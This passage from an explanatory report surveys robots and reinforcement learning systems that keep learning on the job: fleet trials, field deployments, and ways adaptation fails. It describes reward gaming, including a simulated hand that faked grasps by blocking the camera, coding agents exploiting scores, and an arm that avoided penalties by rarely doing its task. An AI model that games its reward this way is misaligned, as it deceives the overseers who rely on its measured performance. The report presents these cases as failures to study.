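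A new one-second stretch of successful movement starts with a weight of 0.5. After each search, the system multiplies every weight by 0.88, then adds 1 to the weight of any stretch that lies wholly inside a match. One match takes a new stretch from 0.5 to 0.44 + 1 = 1.44. A stretch that matched every failure would approach a weight of 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, and would come up in training nearly 17 times as often as a new one. Once the robots stop failing at the lid, the extra weight shrinks.

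Concentrating on failures makes sense when a task has several stages. If a robot succeeds at one stage 95 percent of the time and at a second stage 70 percent of the time, it completes both in 66.5 percent of attempts. Halving the failures in the weaker stage raises this to about 81 percent, while halving them in the stronger stage raises it only to about 68 percent.

Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times per task, 60 times on each of the two test robots. For comparison, they ran their own version of RECAP from the same starting policy and had six people do the same tasks by steering the arms remotely. The table gives success rates in percent.

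| Task | Robots that practised | Before practice | After practice | RECAP | People steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 91.7 | 82.5 |
| Plugging in a charger and placing a phone | 16 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 71.7 |
| Screwing together a stool | 32 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| Packing a phone and accessories | 96 | 79.2 | 98.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

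In phone packing, failures fell from 25 in 120 attempts to 2, which is hard to attribute to chance. In the flower task, successes rose from 118 to 119, too small a change to show whether practice helped.

The comparison with RECAP doesn't establish which method is better with equal data. Yu and colleagues ran one iteration of RECAP, with 458 new recordings for phone packing, whereas the robots in their own 96-robot run made 9,834 attempts. Their RECAP run also left out the special pre-training that Amin and colleagues use. The table therefore shows only that a lot of fleet practice beat a small amount of RECAP training.

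Testing on two other robots makes this stronger evidence than testing on the robots that practised, because robots of the same model differ in performance. During the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs, although all four used the same policy. But the tests changed little besides the robot. In the T-shirt task, for example, the robots practised on pink, green and blue shirts, and the test used the same three colours.

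### When practice made robots worse

In several cases in the same trial, learning made a policy worse. At an earlier stage, Yu and colleagues trained a policy on corrections collected with a single robot. Its success rate on the stool task fell from 63.3 percent to 2 of 120 attempts, and on phone charging from 15.8 percent to 1 of 120. They suspect that the policy had overfit to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. It may still have worked on the robot that collected the corrections, so a test on that robot could have missed the problem.

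Unaided practice also lowered success rates in small fleets. Success at phone packing fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent with eight robots practising, and to 50.8 percent with four. Success at phone charging fell from 60 to 40 percent with two robots. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so smaller fleets also collected less data, and the trial can't separate the effect of fleet size from that of the amount of data. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet collects too few kinds of success to correct the failures it encounters.

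Even with 16 robots, the result depended on settings whose best values nobody could have known in advance, such as how often the robots received an updated policy. Phone packing reached 86.7 percent with updates every 500 training steps, but only 75 percent with updates every 100 steps, which was below where it started.

Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a small training step on the policy's own successes improves it, and that favouring the successes that match failures improves it more. Their trial on real robots agreed with the second claim but not the first. When they switched off the search and trained on all successes equally, the success rate for phone packing fell from its starting 79.2 percent to 64.2 percent. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers a single small step using successes from the current policy, while the robots took thousands of steps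 and also used recordings from older versions.

Yu and colleagues found these declines because they compared each policy's performance on a fixed task with its initial performance. A robot that kept learning at a customer's site would need the same comparison.

### One policy for several jobs

RECAP and the fleet trial both train a separate policy for each task. Wang and colleagues used a single policy for all eight tasks that their sixteen robots worked on while learning. Four tasks involved restocking a grocery shop, with varied layouts, items and instructions. The other four were long tasks of three to five minutes: brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit juice and packing shoes into a box.

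The robots learned in two stages. In the offline stage, the policy trained on demonstrations, recordings of earlier policies, and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. In the online stage, the robots worked for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of experience, and received a new version of the policy every 50 training steps.

The reward was 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. A network called the critic learns to score a short sequence of movements in a given situation by how likely it is to lead to a success, with sooner successes counting for more. This requires an estimate of how promising the next situation is, which the system takes from the range of scores for the actions in the recordings. It uses a higher point in that range when the scores are consistent, and a lower one when they are widely spread and the estimate is less certain. It doesn't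 use the average because one good way of doing something would have little effect on it if the recordings contained many bad ones.

The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic scores highly, without moving too far from a fixed reference policy trained on demonstrations. The target is:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

Here λ sets how far the policy may move from the reference policy. If one action scores higher than another by λ, the odds of choosing it over the other grow by a factor of about 2.7. An action that the reference policy would almost never take stays unlikely, even if the critic scores it highly. This limits the damage from a mistaken critic, but also limits what the robot can discover. The system scores people's corrections by how the attempt ended, like any other movement, whereas RECAP treats them as good.

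Wang and colleagues report an average score of 95 percent, but this figure combines two kinds of measurement. Each attempt at a grocery task either succeeds or fails. For the long jobs, evaluators average the scores for each step, giving 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a slightly flawed success or one that took a second try, and nothing for a failure. The policy scored 0.91 on the long jobs, so if the eight tasks count equally, it must have averaged about 0.99 on the grocery tasks.

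A step score can be much higher than the share of jobs completed. A robot that does five of the six steps in making tea scores 0.83 but may not serve any tea. If every lost point came from a failed step, and steps failed independently, a score of 0.91 on a six-step job would mean the robot completed the whole job about 57 percent of the time. The actual completion rate is probably higher, since some of the lost points were for small flaws.

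The comparisons within the trial are more useful than the headline number because they use the same scoring. On the long jobs, a policy trained only on demonstrations scored 0.68, and Wang and colleagues' own version of RECAP scored 0.77. Their policy scored 0.79 after the offline stage and 0.91 after the four hours online. The gain from 0.79 to 0.91 is the clearest measure in any of these trials of what learning on the job adds to a model that has already learned what it can from old recordings. The result doesn't show whether the policy would keep improving, or hold steady, over another four weeks.

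### Coding agents that run the trials

In all of these trials, engineers chose the learning method. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run software, choose it instead. Once the experimenters have built the environment, an agent decides how a two-armed robot should learn a task, tests the method on the real robot, looks at the result and tries something else. It can train a neural network on demonstrations, use reinforcement learning on the robot, write an ordinary program with no learned network, or combine these. The experimenters compared OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code. They found that success rates rose faster when the agents had more robots and more computation.

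*ENPIRE* counts a rollout as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. The paper argues that recovering from mistakes matters in delicate tasks, as does succeeding on the first try. That is reasonable, since a person threading a needle also gets several tries, but it means we can't compare these success rates with ones from a stricter test.

Suppose a robot picks up a pin on one try in four, and each try is independent of the others. It succeeds 25 percent of the time if only the first try counts. Yu and colleagues end most attempts after three empty grasps in a row, so under their rule it would succeed about 58 percent of the time. With eight tries it would succeed 90 percent of the time, though it is no better at picking up pins. Allowing retries is also fair only when a failed try leaves things as they were, as with picking up a pin but not with catching a falling glass.

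Running the search on real robots prevents the agent from exploiting a simulator's errors, which As and colleagues found are often large for tasks with a lot of contact. The agent can still exploit the scoring, though. If it tries dozens of methods and keeps the one with the best score, that score will tend to overstate how good the method is, because some of its lead was luck. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh attempts, preferably ones the agent had no part in designing, corrects for this.

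Agents that write ordinary programs might make verification easier, since engineers can read the programs. It is unclear whether such programs can handle tasks as messy as folding laundry.

### People still label, reset and watch

All of this practice still requires human labour. Amin and colleagues say that their system relies on people to label outcomes, step in with corrections and reset the scene. Yu and colleagues removed the corrections but still needed people for labelling and resets. In their 96-robot run, the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, and operators had to label each one, prepare the scene for the next and watch for safety. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 robots were moving at any moment. The rest were mostly waiting for resets, and a few were out of action with faults.

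This matters for trust because the operators' labels serve as the reward. If a tired operator passes a badly folded shirt, the whole fleet learns that the fold was good, much as the worn-out fall sensor misled the courtyard robot. Outside the laboratory, nobody resets the scene between attempts, so a delivery robot that knocks over a bicycle starts its next attempt with the bicycle on the path.

Because RECAP works in batches, each new version of the policy can be tested before it goes back to work. The systems of Yu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues have no such pause, since they update the policy while the robots work. Yet Yu and colleagues, like Amin and colleagues, measured success on a saved version of the policy, so their results give little evidence about how the version an hour later would have performed.

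### What counts as a failure

All of the trials measure whether the robot did the job, and none of the headline figures measures harm. Some harmful mistakes count as failures, but they count the same as harmless failures. An espresso attempt fails if the robot drops the portafilter or spills the coffee, and a flower-arranging attempt fails if the robot knocks over the vase. In the stool task, an attempt ends in failure if the robot pokes the table or makes no progress for more than 25 seconds.

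When a robot learns from these labels, this affects what it learns as well as what the experimenters report. In RECAP, every failed attempt gets the same large penalty, plus −1 for each step before it ends. An espresso robot that runs out of time after 200 seconds has used 10,000 steps, while one that spills the coffee after 60 seconds has used 3,000 if the attempt ends there. Taken literally, the formula scores the spill 7,000 points higher than the timeout.

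With coffee, this hardly matters, and the penalty for failure is large enough that the robot tries hard to avoid both. But the courtyard robot showed that the risks a robot takes depend on the relative sizes of its penalties. If a robot works among people, a late delivery and a collision need very different penalties, and someone has to record collisions separately, along with the near misses that come before them. Practice can then reduce both collisions and late deliveries, and a trial can show whether it did.

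## Field records of learning systems outdoors and in industry

The robots in those trials worked for hours or days, mostly in rooms their makers had set up. Some faults appear only over months. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that most benchmarks last seconds or minutes, and that a robot that reliably finishes one task may still lose a skill over several rounds of training, or stop because a battery or network fails. There are longer records from uncontrolled conditions for balloons, a chemical plant, office and care-home robots, a ride-hailing service and the cooling of large buildings.

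### Frozen policies in the stratosphere and a chemical plant

Loon, a company under Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to bring internet access to places without it. A balloon can only go up or down, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows the right way. It can measure the wind only where it is and where it has just been, and forecasts for everywhere else are sometimes wrong. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), by Loon's chief technology officer, describes how Loon and Google trained a policy on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. The policy did not learn during real flights, but engineers added a safety layer around it and released new versions between tests.

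The main test lasted 39 days over the Pacific and covered nearly 3,000 flight hours, or about three balloons in the air at a time. The balloons had to stay within 50 km of a fixed point. Loon deliberately chose an area where its older, hand-designed controller was known to do very well. The learned policy still kept its balloons in range more often. It also used less power, drifting where the older controller tended to rush at the target, overshoot and turn back. Loon then moved the policy into normal service, but the company closed in 2021, so the service record is short.

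ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company, runs a distillation column at a chemical plant to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-systems maker Yokogawa, explains how the two companies automated this. They trained a policy in a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators then read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the policy moved the valves itself, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and automatic shut-offs still active.

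The system first ran the column alone for 35 days, in January and February 2022. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could switch it off, because it was operating the valves in ways they had never thought of. Nobody took over from the system. The midwinter run did not test the policy in summer, but Yokogawa (2023) reports that over the following year control stayed stable across outside temperatures about 40°C apart, with 40 percent less steam than under manual control. By 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years.

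This policy is frozen between releases. Engineers installed a new version in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, so the four years cover at least two policies. Yokogawa also says that the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, possibly a later one. The 40 percent figure compares the column with how operators ran it before, so it includes the effects of any other changes since then. The four years of operation are stronger evidence, because feedstock changes, seasons and maintenance made them a severe test, though only on one column with two valves.

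### Robots that learned their buildings

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) put wheeled robots to work in a security company's office in England and a care home in Vienna. The robots patrolled, checked fire doors, guided visitors and showed the day's menu on a touchscreen. They ran for 104 days in total over four deployments in 2014 and 2015. The longest run without expert help lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, while another ended because a decorator switched the robot off.

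Running time alone can overstate a robot's performance, since an idle robot can run for a long time. Hawes and colleagues therefore also measured the share of permitted working time each robot spent on tasks, which was a little over half in the 2015 deployments. They counted failures too, and much of the robots' endurance came from repeated attempts to recover. When a robot could not find a way forward, it would wait, back up or ask a passer-by for help, and 707 of 1,700 such attempts worked. Robots stuck on carpet freed themselves in only 16 of 263 attempts.

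The robots' basic movement was fixed, and people drew their maps. But each robot recorded how long every stretch of its route took and how often it got through at different times of day, and used these records to plan its routes. The care-home robot also learned when and where people used its screen. Interactions per day rose over the deployment, but Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, so the rise may have come from residents getting used to the robot rather than from what the robot learned.

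Hawes and colleagues' better evidence comes from the office, where the robot learned to predict, from the first fifth of a person's walking path, which kind of path it was. They increased the predictor's training data from one week to five, a week at a time. A score that combines missed and false identifications, with 1 as perfect, rose from 0.29 to 0.53. They tested every version on the same later week, so a change in the office can't explain the improvement. A decade later, *Physical AI* still cites these robots for improvement during sustained service.

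### Lyft's driver matching

Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, matches drivers to riders every few seconds. The nearest car isn't always the best choice, because each trip moves a driver to a new place, where there may be plenty of passengers or none. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a system that estimates what a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours, and corrects the estimate from each trip. Leaving out the discount for later earnings, the correction is:

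new value = old value + α × (fare + value at destination − old value)

Here α sets how quickly the estimates change. Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7am can expect to earn $225 and gets a $45 trip to San Francisco, where a driver arriving at 7:40 can expect to earn another $200. The total of $245 is $20 more than the estimate, so if α is 0.1, the Oakland value rises by $2 to $227. Waiting without a passenger lowers the value. The matching procedure then picks the set of driver-rider pairings with the largest total expected gain.

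Lyft's matching system keeps learning while in use. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when there were many riders and few drivers, its values rose well above the previous week's, then came back down within days. But Lyft limited what could change. Its engineers decided that a deep neural network was not transparent enough for such a critical job, so they used adjustable values for areas, times and types of car, which people can view on a map. The rule that turns these values into matches stays fixed.

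### How a switchback experiment works

Lyft tested the system by switching whole regions back and forth between the new system and the old one, a design known as a switchback experiment. Giving the new system to only half of the riders would have understated its effect, because both halves share the same cars. If the new system put drivers in better places, riders in the other half would benefit too.

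This example shows how the schedule works for two Friday periods in one city. A coin toss decides which system runs in the earlier period of week 1. The other system runs in the later period, and the order is reversed in week 2. The numbers are invented and show how many requests per 1,000 were not matched with a driver.

| Period | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4pm to 10pm | Old system: 120 | New system: 100 |
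| Friday 10pm to 4am | New system: 70 | Old system: 80 |

Across both weeks, failures average 100 under the old system and 85 under the new one, a cut of 15 percent. The new system seems to cut failures by 42 percent in week 1 and raise them by 25 percent in week 2, but neither figure is right, because finding a car is harder in the early evening whichever system is running. If week 2 had been busier throughout, both systems would have suffered, since each runs once in each week.

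Just after a switch, drivers are still where the previous system left them. Azagirre and colleagues found that most measures took two to three hours to settle, so they needed periods of more than four hours and discarded the data on either side of each switch. Discarding the first three hours of a six-hour period, for example, removes half the data. Longer periods also allow fewer comparisons per week, which is partly why the experiment ran for a month across all of Lyft's regions.

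Under Lyft's new system, the share of requests left without a driver fell by 13 percent and rider cancellations fell by 3 percent. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it adopted the system everywhere in 2021.

Behdin and colleagues present this as a success for continued learning. It may be, but the new system also looked ahead, while the old one considered only the current match. A system using fixed values estimated from last month's trips would look ahead too, and other ride-hailing companies had already used values that stayed fixed for about a week. Separating the effect of continued learning from that of looking ahead would require a switchback experiment with a third system that uses fixed values.

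### Cooling that learned every day

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of test on two cooling plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes their system chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. The reward was the negative of the energy used. The system retrained its neural networks daily on all the data collected so far.

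The team trained on the real plant because they had no accurate simulator and the old controller's records contained little information about the effects of different settings. That controller followed fixed rules and nearly always chose the same settings, so networks trained on its records tended to ignore the settings.

The system also had to keep within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on their effects, such as temperatures in the pipes. A program can enforce limits on settings directly, but it has to predict the effects, so the system used predictions from several networks and added a margin for disagreement between them. For example, suppose the water must stay below 8°C. If the networks predict 7.5°C on average with a spread of 0.2°C, the total is 7.7°C and the setting passes. If they predict 7.4°C with a spread of 0.8°C, the total is 8.2°C and the system rejects the setting, even though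 the average prediction is lower. From the remaining settings, the system usually picked the one with the lowest expected energy use, and occasionally tried one it was unsure about.

As the networks changed, the engineers also checked them against their own knowledge of the plant before the networks acted. For instance, they would use a network to predict how energy use would change if a chiller's target temperature moved by half a degree, and compare the prediction with what they expected.

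For three months at each site, the new system and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The new system saved 9 percent of the energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. At one of the sites, the savings grew over the test. Luo and colleagues suggest that this could have come from learning, from software fixes they made during the test, or from cooler autumn weather, which left more room for savings. Running a frozen copy of the early policy every third day could have separated the effect of learning from that of the weather. But with about 90 days available, each system would have had only 30, and the team found such comparisons infeasible in the time they had.

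*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source, though Luo and colleagues say their algorithm resembles Google's. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) states that evidence from deployment in data-centre cooling generally "has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication".

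### Factories and homes since 2025

Several companies now say that their robots learn while working, but few publish records covering weeks of operation. The Chinese company AgiBot put a learning system on a pilot production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) repeats the company's claims that robots learn a new skill in tens of minutes and then complete every task "over extended operation", but it doesn't give the length of that operation or the number of attempts.

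Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* reports that, after a few days of learning, the company's robots went from 78 to 99 percent success at lifting totes with two arms, and from 80 to 98 percent at picking items out of a cluttered tote. Like RECAP's gains, these came from practice. Humanoid describes learning across whole working fleets as a future step. Reimagine Robotics, founded by former Google DeepMind staff, has workers correct its robots on the spot as the robots tend 3D printers and take apart hard drives. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that 'learn on the job'* bases this account on a media release and gives no performance figures.

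Learning systems in homes are further behind. The Astribot Team's *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) shows robots packing a backpack and lifting out a rubbish bag. Developers retrain the policies offline on recordings from deployed robots, so the policies do not change between releases. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a study in which people with no robotics experience teach a robot household tasks over three visits.

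*Learning to Live* (2026) follows one robot through one continuous day and points out that such a day can't be re-enacted to see whether a different version of the robot would have done better. Experimenters can replay the recording to a new version, but the recording won't change in response to what that version does.

### How many keep learning

| System | Length of record | Policy in use | Compared with |
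|---|---|---|---|
| Loon balloons | 39 days, then normal service | Frozen | Older controller |
| ENEOS column | 35 days, then over four years | Frozen between releases | Earlier manual operation |
| STRANDS robots | 104 days in total, longest run 28 | Kept learning routes and habits | No control group |
| Building cooling | Three months at each of two sites | Kept learning, daily | Old controller on alternate days |
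| Lyft matching | One-month test, then normal service | Kept learning, trip by trip | Old system in a switchback |

Three of these five kept learning. The share is probably much lower among learning systems in general, since Behdin and colleagues say, without giving a count, that most deployed reinforcement learning systems are frozen. Among the newer robots, AgiBot's and Reimagine's learn on site, according to their makers, while Astribot's don't change until the next release.

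The three that kept learning also did so within narrow bounds. Lyft's system changes dollar values, and the STRANDS robots updated their estimates of routes and people while their driving stayed the same. In the cooling plants, whole networks changed overnight, but the limits on the settings stayed fixed. None of the three involved a robot whose entire way of moving changed while it worked among people.

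Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where the system can practise extensively, in reality or in an accurate simulator, and where the way its environment works changes little. This helps explain the split between frozen and learning systems. Loon and ENEOS had good simulators, while the cooling team had none and Lyft's market could change within hours.

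The people who built or ran these systems also wrote the records, and a company whose controller failed early has little reason to publish. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the five successes about how often such attempts succeed, but they do show that success is possible and how long these systems worked.

### Farms, forests and reefs

Learning and testing are both harder in living environments than in a building or a taxi market. On a farm, feedback is slow. The 96 robots in the fleet trial made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone in a single run. A grower with 96 plots, each harvested once a year, would need more than a century to collect as many harvests. Those harvests would also be less informative than their number suggests, because a drought affects all the plots at once.

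Delay also affects how much weight a system gives to an outcome. If a watering system decides once a day and its discount factor γ is 0.99, damage that appears a year later counts for only 2.6 percent of its size. For it to count for 90 percent, γ would have to be about 0.9997, and the system would then have to work out which of several hundred waterings did the harm. Luo and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in their buildings. The order in which chillers switch on could change only every few weeks, so they did not let the system control it.

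One response is to train in a simulator. *WOFOSTGym* (2025) simulates 23 annual crops and two perennial ones, and warns that a policy that does well there may not do well in field trials. Greenhouses are a middle option between simulators and open fields, since their walls keep out some of the weather and growers can run several compartments at once. *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (2025) surveys attempts to fully automate greenhouse control decisions.

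Seasons make catastrophic forgetting harder to detect. A system's learned responses to drought can degrade for most of a year before the system has to use them again, and a three-month test covers only one or two seasons.

Other organisms also adapt to what the system does, whereas physical hazards such as ice do not. Birds, for example, learn that a scaring machine is harmless. If a robot pulls up every weed it recognises, the weeds that survive to set seed will be those that look most like the crop, so weeds will become harder to recognise each year. Hand weeding has had this effect in rice paddies, where some barnyard grass now closely resembles rice. A weeding robot that had stopped learning would become less accurate because of its own weeding. One that kept learning could adapt to the changing weeds, but its corrections would in turn affect which weeds reproduced.

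The reward can favor the wrong behavior here as well. If a system is meant to protect a rare animal but is rewarded for the number of sightings, it can increase its reward by making the animals easier to see, perhaps by clearing the undergrowth they hide in.

Finally, nobody can reset an ecosystem, which rules out the best test in this section, alternating between systems. Lyft could do this because its drivers spread out again within three hours. If a robot removes coral-eating starfish from a reef, the reef does not return to its earlier state when the experimenter switches the robot off. The experimenter has to compare different reefs instead, but starfish larvae drift between them, much as Lyft's drivers served both groups of riders. Reefs far enough apart to prevent this will differ in currents and temperature, so the comparison needs many reefs and several years. A policy that keeps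 changing would be a different policy by the end of the study, and restoring an earlier version would not bring back anything a newer version had killed.

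## Experiments and accidents in which adaptation failed

Those field records describe systems that worked, so this section draws on accidents and on experiments designed to cause failures. In a changing environment, a learner can forget an old skill, gradually lose the ability to learn, find a way to earn its reward without doing the job, or adjust itself until the machine becomes unstable.

### When forgetting is a fault

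A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so learning a new task changes weights that an old task relied on. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the damage to old skills is greatest when the new task needs very different internal representations. One of the oldest remedies is to mix stored examples of old tasks into the training, but the number of stored examples grows with every task.

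A system should sometimes forget what it has learned. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that contradict what a system has learned from changes that only add to it. Once the university asks for two metres of distance instead of one, the courtyard robot should forget its old habit. If frost arrives, what the robot has learned about rain is still correct, and it will need that in March. Blocking all forgetting would preserve the one-metre habit, while adapting as fast as possible could erase the rain skill.

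### Forgetting a safety limit

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three simulated robots keep to a safety limit while their circumstances change. The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, earns points for speed but must stay under about 3.2 metres a second. Over eight million steps, the simulator removed its back or front leg, or restored the missing one, after every million. The ant, a four-legged robot, went through the same sequence but lost two legs at a time. The third robot, an arm, learned to close a tap, press a button and shut a drawer, then went through all three tasks again. A coffee mug stood in its way, and the arm was penalised for every degree the mug tilted.

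The limits never changed. Only the body or the task did.

The table gives averages over five runs for the half-cheetah and the arm. "Lost" is the drop in performance when a robot returned to an earlier condition, as an approximate share of what it had gained by learning.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Lost | Speeding cost | Arm: success | Lost | Mug cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning, ignores limits | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
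| CPO, built to respect limits | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Protects weights that old tasks used | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Same, plus cost subtracted from reward | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| Protects mainly the weights that acted safely | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

CPO cut the cheetah's speeding by 93 percent but lost more than half of what it had learned about each body. On the arm, its mug violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and jumped again when the button task returned. The rule about the mug never changed, so the arm had apparently learned to be careful with the mug while closing a tap and had to learn it again for a button. Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to keep both the limits and the earlier skills. However, mug violations varied enormously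 between runs, so they are only a rough guide.

### A partial remedy

The methods in the last three rows all build on elastic weight consolidation. After each task, the system estimates how much each weight mattered, by checking how strongly a small change in it would alter the probability of the actions the robot took. Later training then adds this penalty:

penalty = (λ/2) × sum over all weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

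Suppose an old task needs a weight at 1 and a new task needs it at 3. Without the penalty, training moves the weight to 3 and performance on the old task drops. If the penalty counts as much as the new task's error, the weight settles at 2, which is not ideal for either task.

The version in the fourth row also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. It had the fewest violations on the cheetah and the ant, and Coursey and colleagues judge it the best compromise. The size of this penalty matters, as it did with the courtyard robot's fall penalty. At each step, the cheetah earns about one point for each metre per second of speed and loses five if it is over the limit, no matter by how much. It earns about 3.2 points a step at 3.2 metres per second and loses one at 4, but a cheetah that could run at 9 would earn 4 points a step by ignoring the limit.

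The subtler method in the last row gives less protection to weights that mattered when the robot was breaking a limit, so that later training can overwrite them. Speeding hardly fell. This is not surprising, because less protection only makes a bad habit easier to change, and the robot was still rewarded for running fast.

It's unclear how much of the successful version's safety came from protecting old weights. On the cheetah, protection alone led to exactly as much forgetting as standard learning. The experiment didn't include a run that subtracted the cost without protecting old weights, which might have done nearly as well.

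In another comparison, Coursey and colleagues added the safety cost to the training error instead of subtracting it from the reward, and violations rose to 6,423. Every figure for this version matches the run with no safety penalty to the last digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak, but it more likely had no effect, because the cost was a fixed number reported by the simulator and gave training no direction in which to move the weights. An engineer reading the code could miss this problem, because the code does include a safety term.

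Adapting was also easier in these experiments than it would be in an open environment, because the learner had the exact time of each change and used it to decide when to store its old weights. A joint that wears out gradually gives no such signal.

### Losing the ability to learn

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe an opposite failure, loss of plasticity, in which the effects of earlier learning make a system steadily worse at learning anything new. Researchers had already reported the effect when Dohare and colleagues published a detailed demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. The later pairs were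 no harder, so the network had become worse at learning them. A simulated ant robot whose grip on the floor kept changing showed a similar decline.

Part of the cause is that many artificial neurons output zero whenever their input is below a threshold. If an update pushes a neuron's input below the threshold in every situation, the neuron no longer affects the result. The learning procedure adjusts each weight according to its effect on the result, so it stops changing that neuron's weights, and the neuron stays inactive. Dohare and colleagues preserved the network's ability to learn by continually replacing a small fraction of the least-used neurons with new random ones.

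Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, but protecting old skills can make new ones harder to learn. In the example above, the weight settled at 2 with one old task to protect. With nine old tasks that all need it at 1, it would settle at 1.2, and the robot would barely learn the new task. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that a lifelong learner should have, and keeping old skills while still learning new ones is only one of them. They know of no published evaluation that shows a single system with all ten.

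RECAP's return to the original network at each iteration should also prevent much of this, but a robot that updates itself for years does not return to its original network. Its performance might not fall until its surroundings change, so the loss could go unnoticed. One way to check for it is to give a copy of the robot's network a new task from time to time and compare how fast it learns with how fast the original network did.

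Testing only before and after a change can also miss temporary failures. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply during a transition and later recovers. A robot could pass its rain test in October and December yet be unsafe in the rain for a week in November.

### Earning the reward without doing the job

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human preferences instead of a hand-written reward. A person watched two short clips of the robot and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward. One robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that on the screen it seemed to be holding it.

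The equipment worked, unlike the courtyard robot's worn-out fall sensor, and the person judged honestly. But the person saw only one flat camera view, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. Suppose that early in training the hand manages a real grasp in one attempt in twenty, while a fake grasp fools the viewer one time in five. The fake is then rewarded four times as often, and a better learning procedure makes the robot adopt it sooner. The researchers noticed the trick, so they could fix it by adding thick lines to the scene to help viewers judge depth.

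The robots in the controlled trials also learned from people's labels, so the same thing could happen there. A shirt might look well folded from the labeller's side but have a sleeve bunched up underneath.

Coursey and colleagues' arm shows the reverse case, where a robot avoids a penalty by not doing the job. With the penalty multiplied by five, the arm loses 450 points at every step that a mug lies flat, until the attempt ends. The arm trained this way had a much lower average mug penalty than the standard one, but it completed only 14 percent of its tasks. An arm can keep this penalty low by rarely reaching past the mug, so the safety figures alone make it look like a success.

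### A controller that adjusted itself

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Two of the three aircraft had conventional controllers. The third had the MH-96, which was far simpler than a neural network and had no reward, but kept changing its behaviour in flight in response to what happened to the aircraft.

The quantity it adjusted was the gain, which sets how far the tail surfaces move to correct an error. The right gain depends on the air. Near the edge of space, the surfaces have almost nothing to push against, so the gain needs to be high. Lower down, the same gain is dangerous. To take a simplified example, suppose the plane is pitching one degree per second too fast, and each correction removes a share of the error equal to the gain times the effectiveness of the surfaces:

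- If the product is 0.5, the error shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.
- If it is 1.5, the plane overshoots but settles: 1, −0.5, 0.25.
- If it is 2.5, each correction makes things worse: 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.4.

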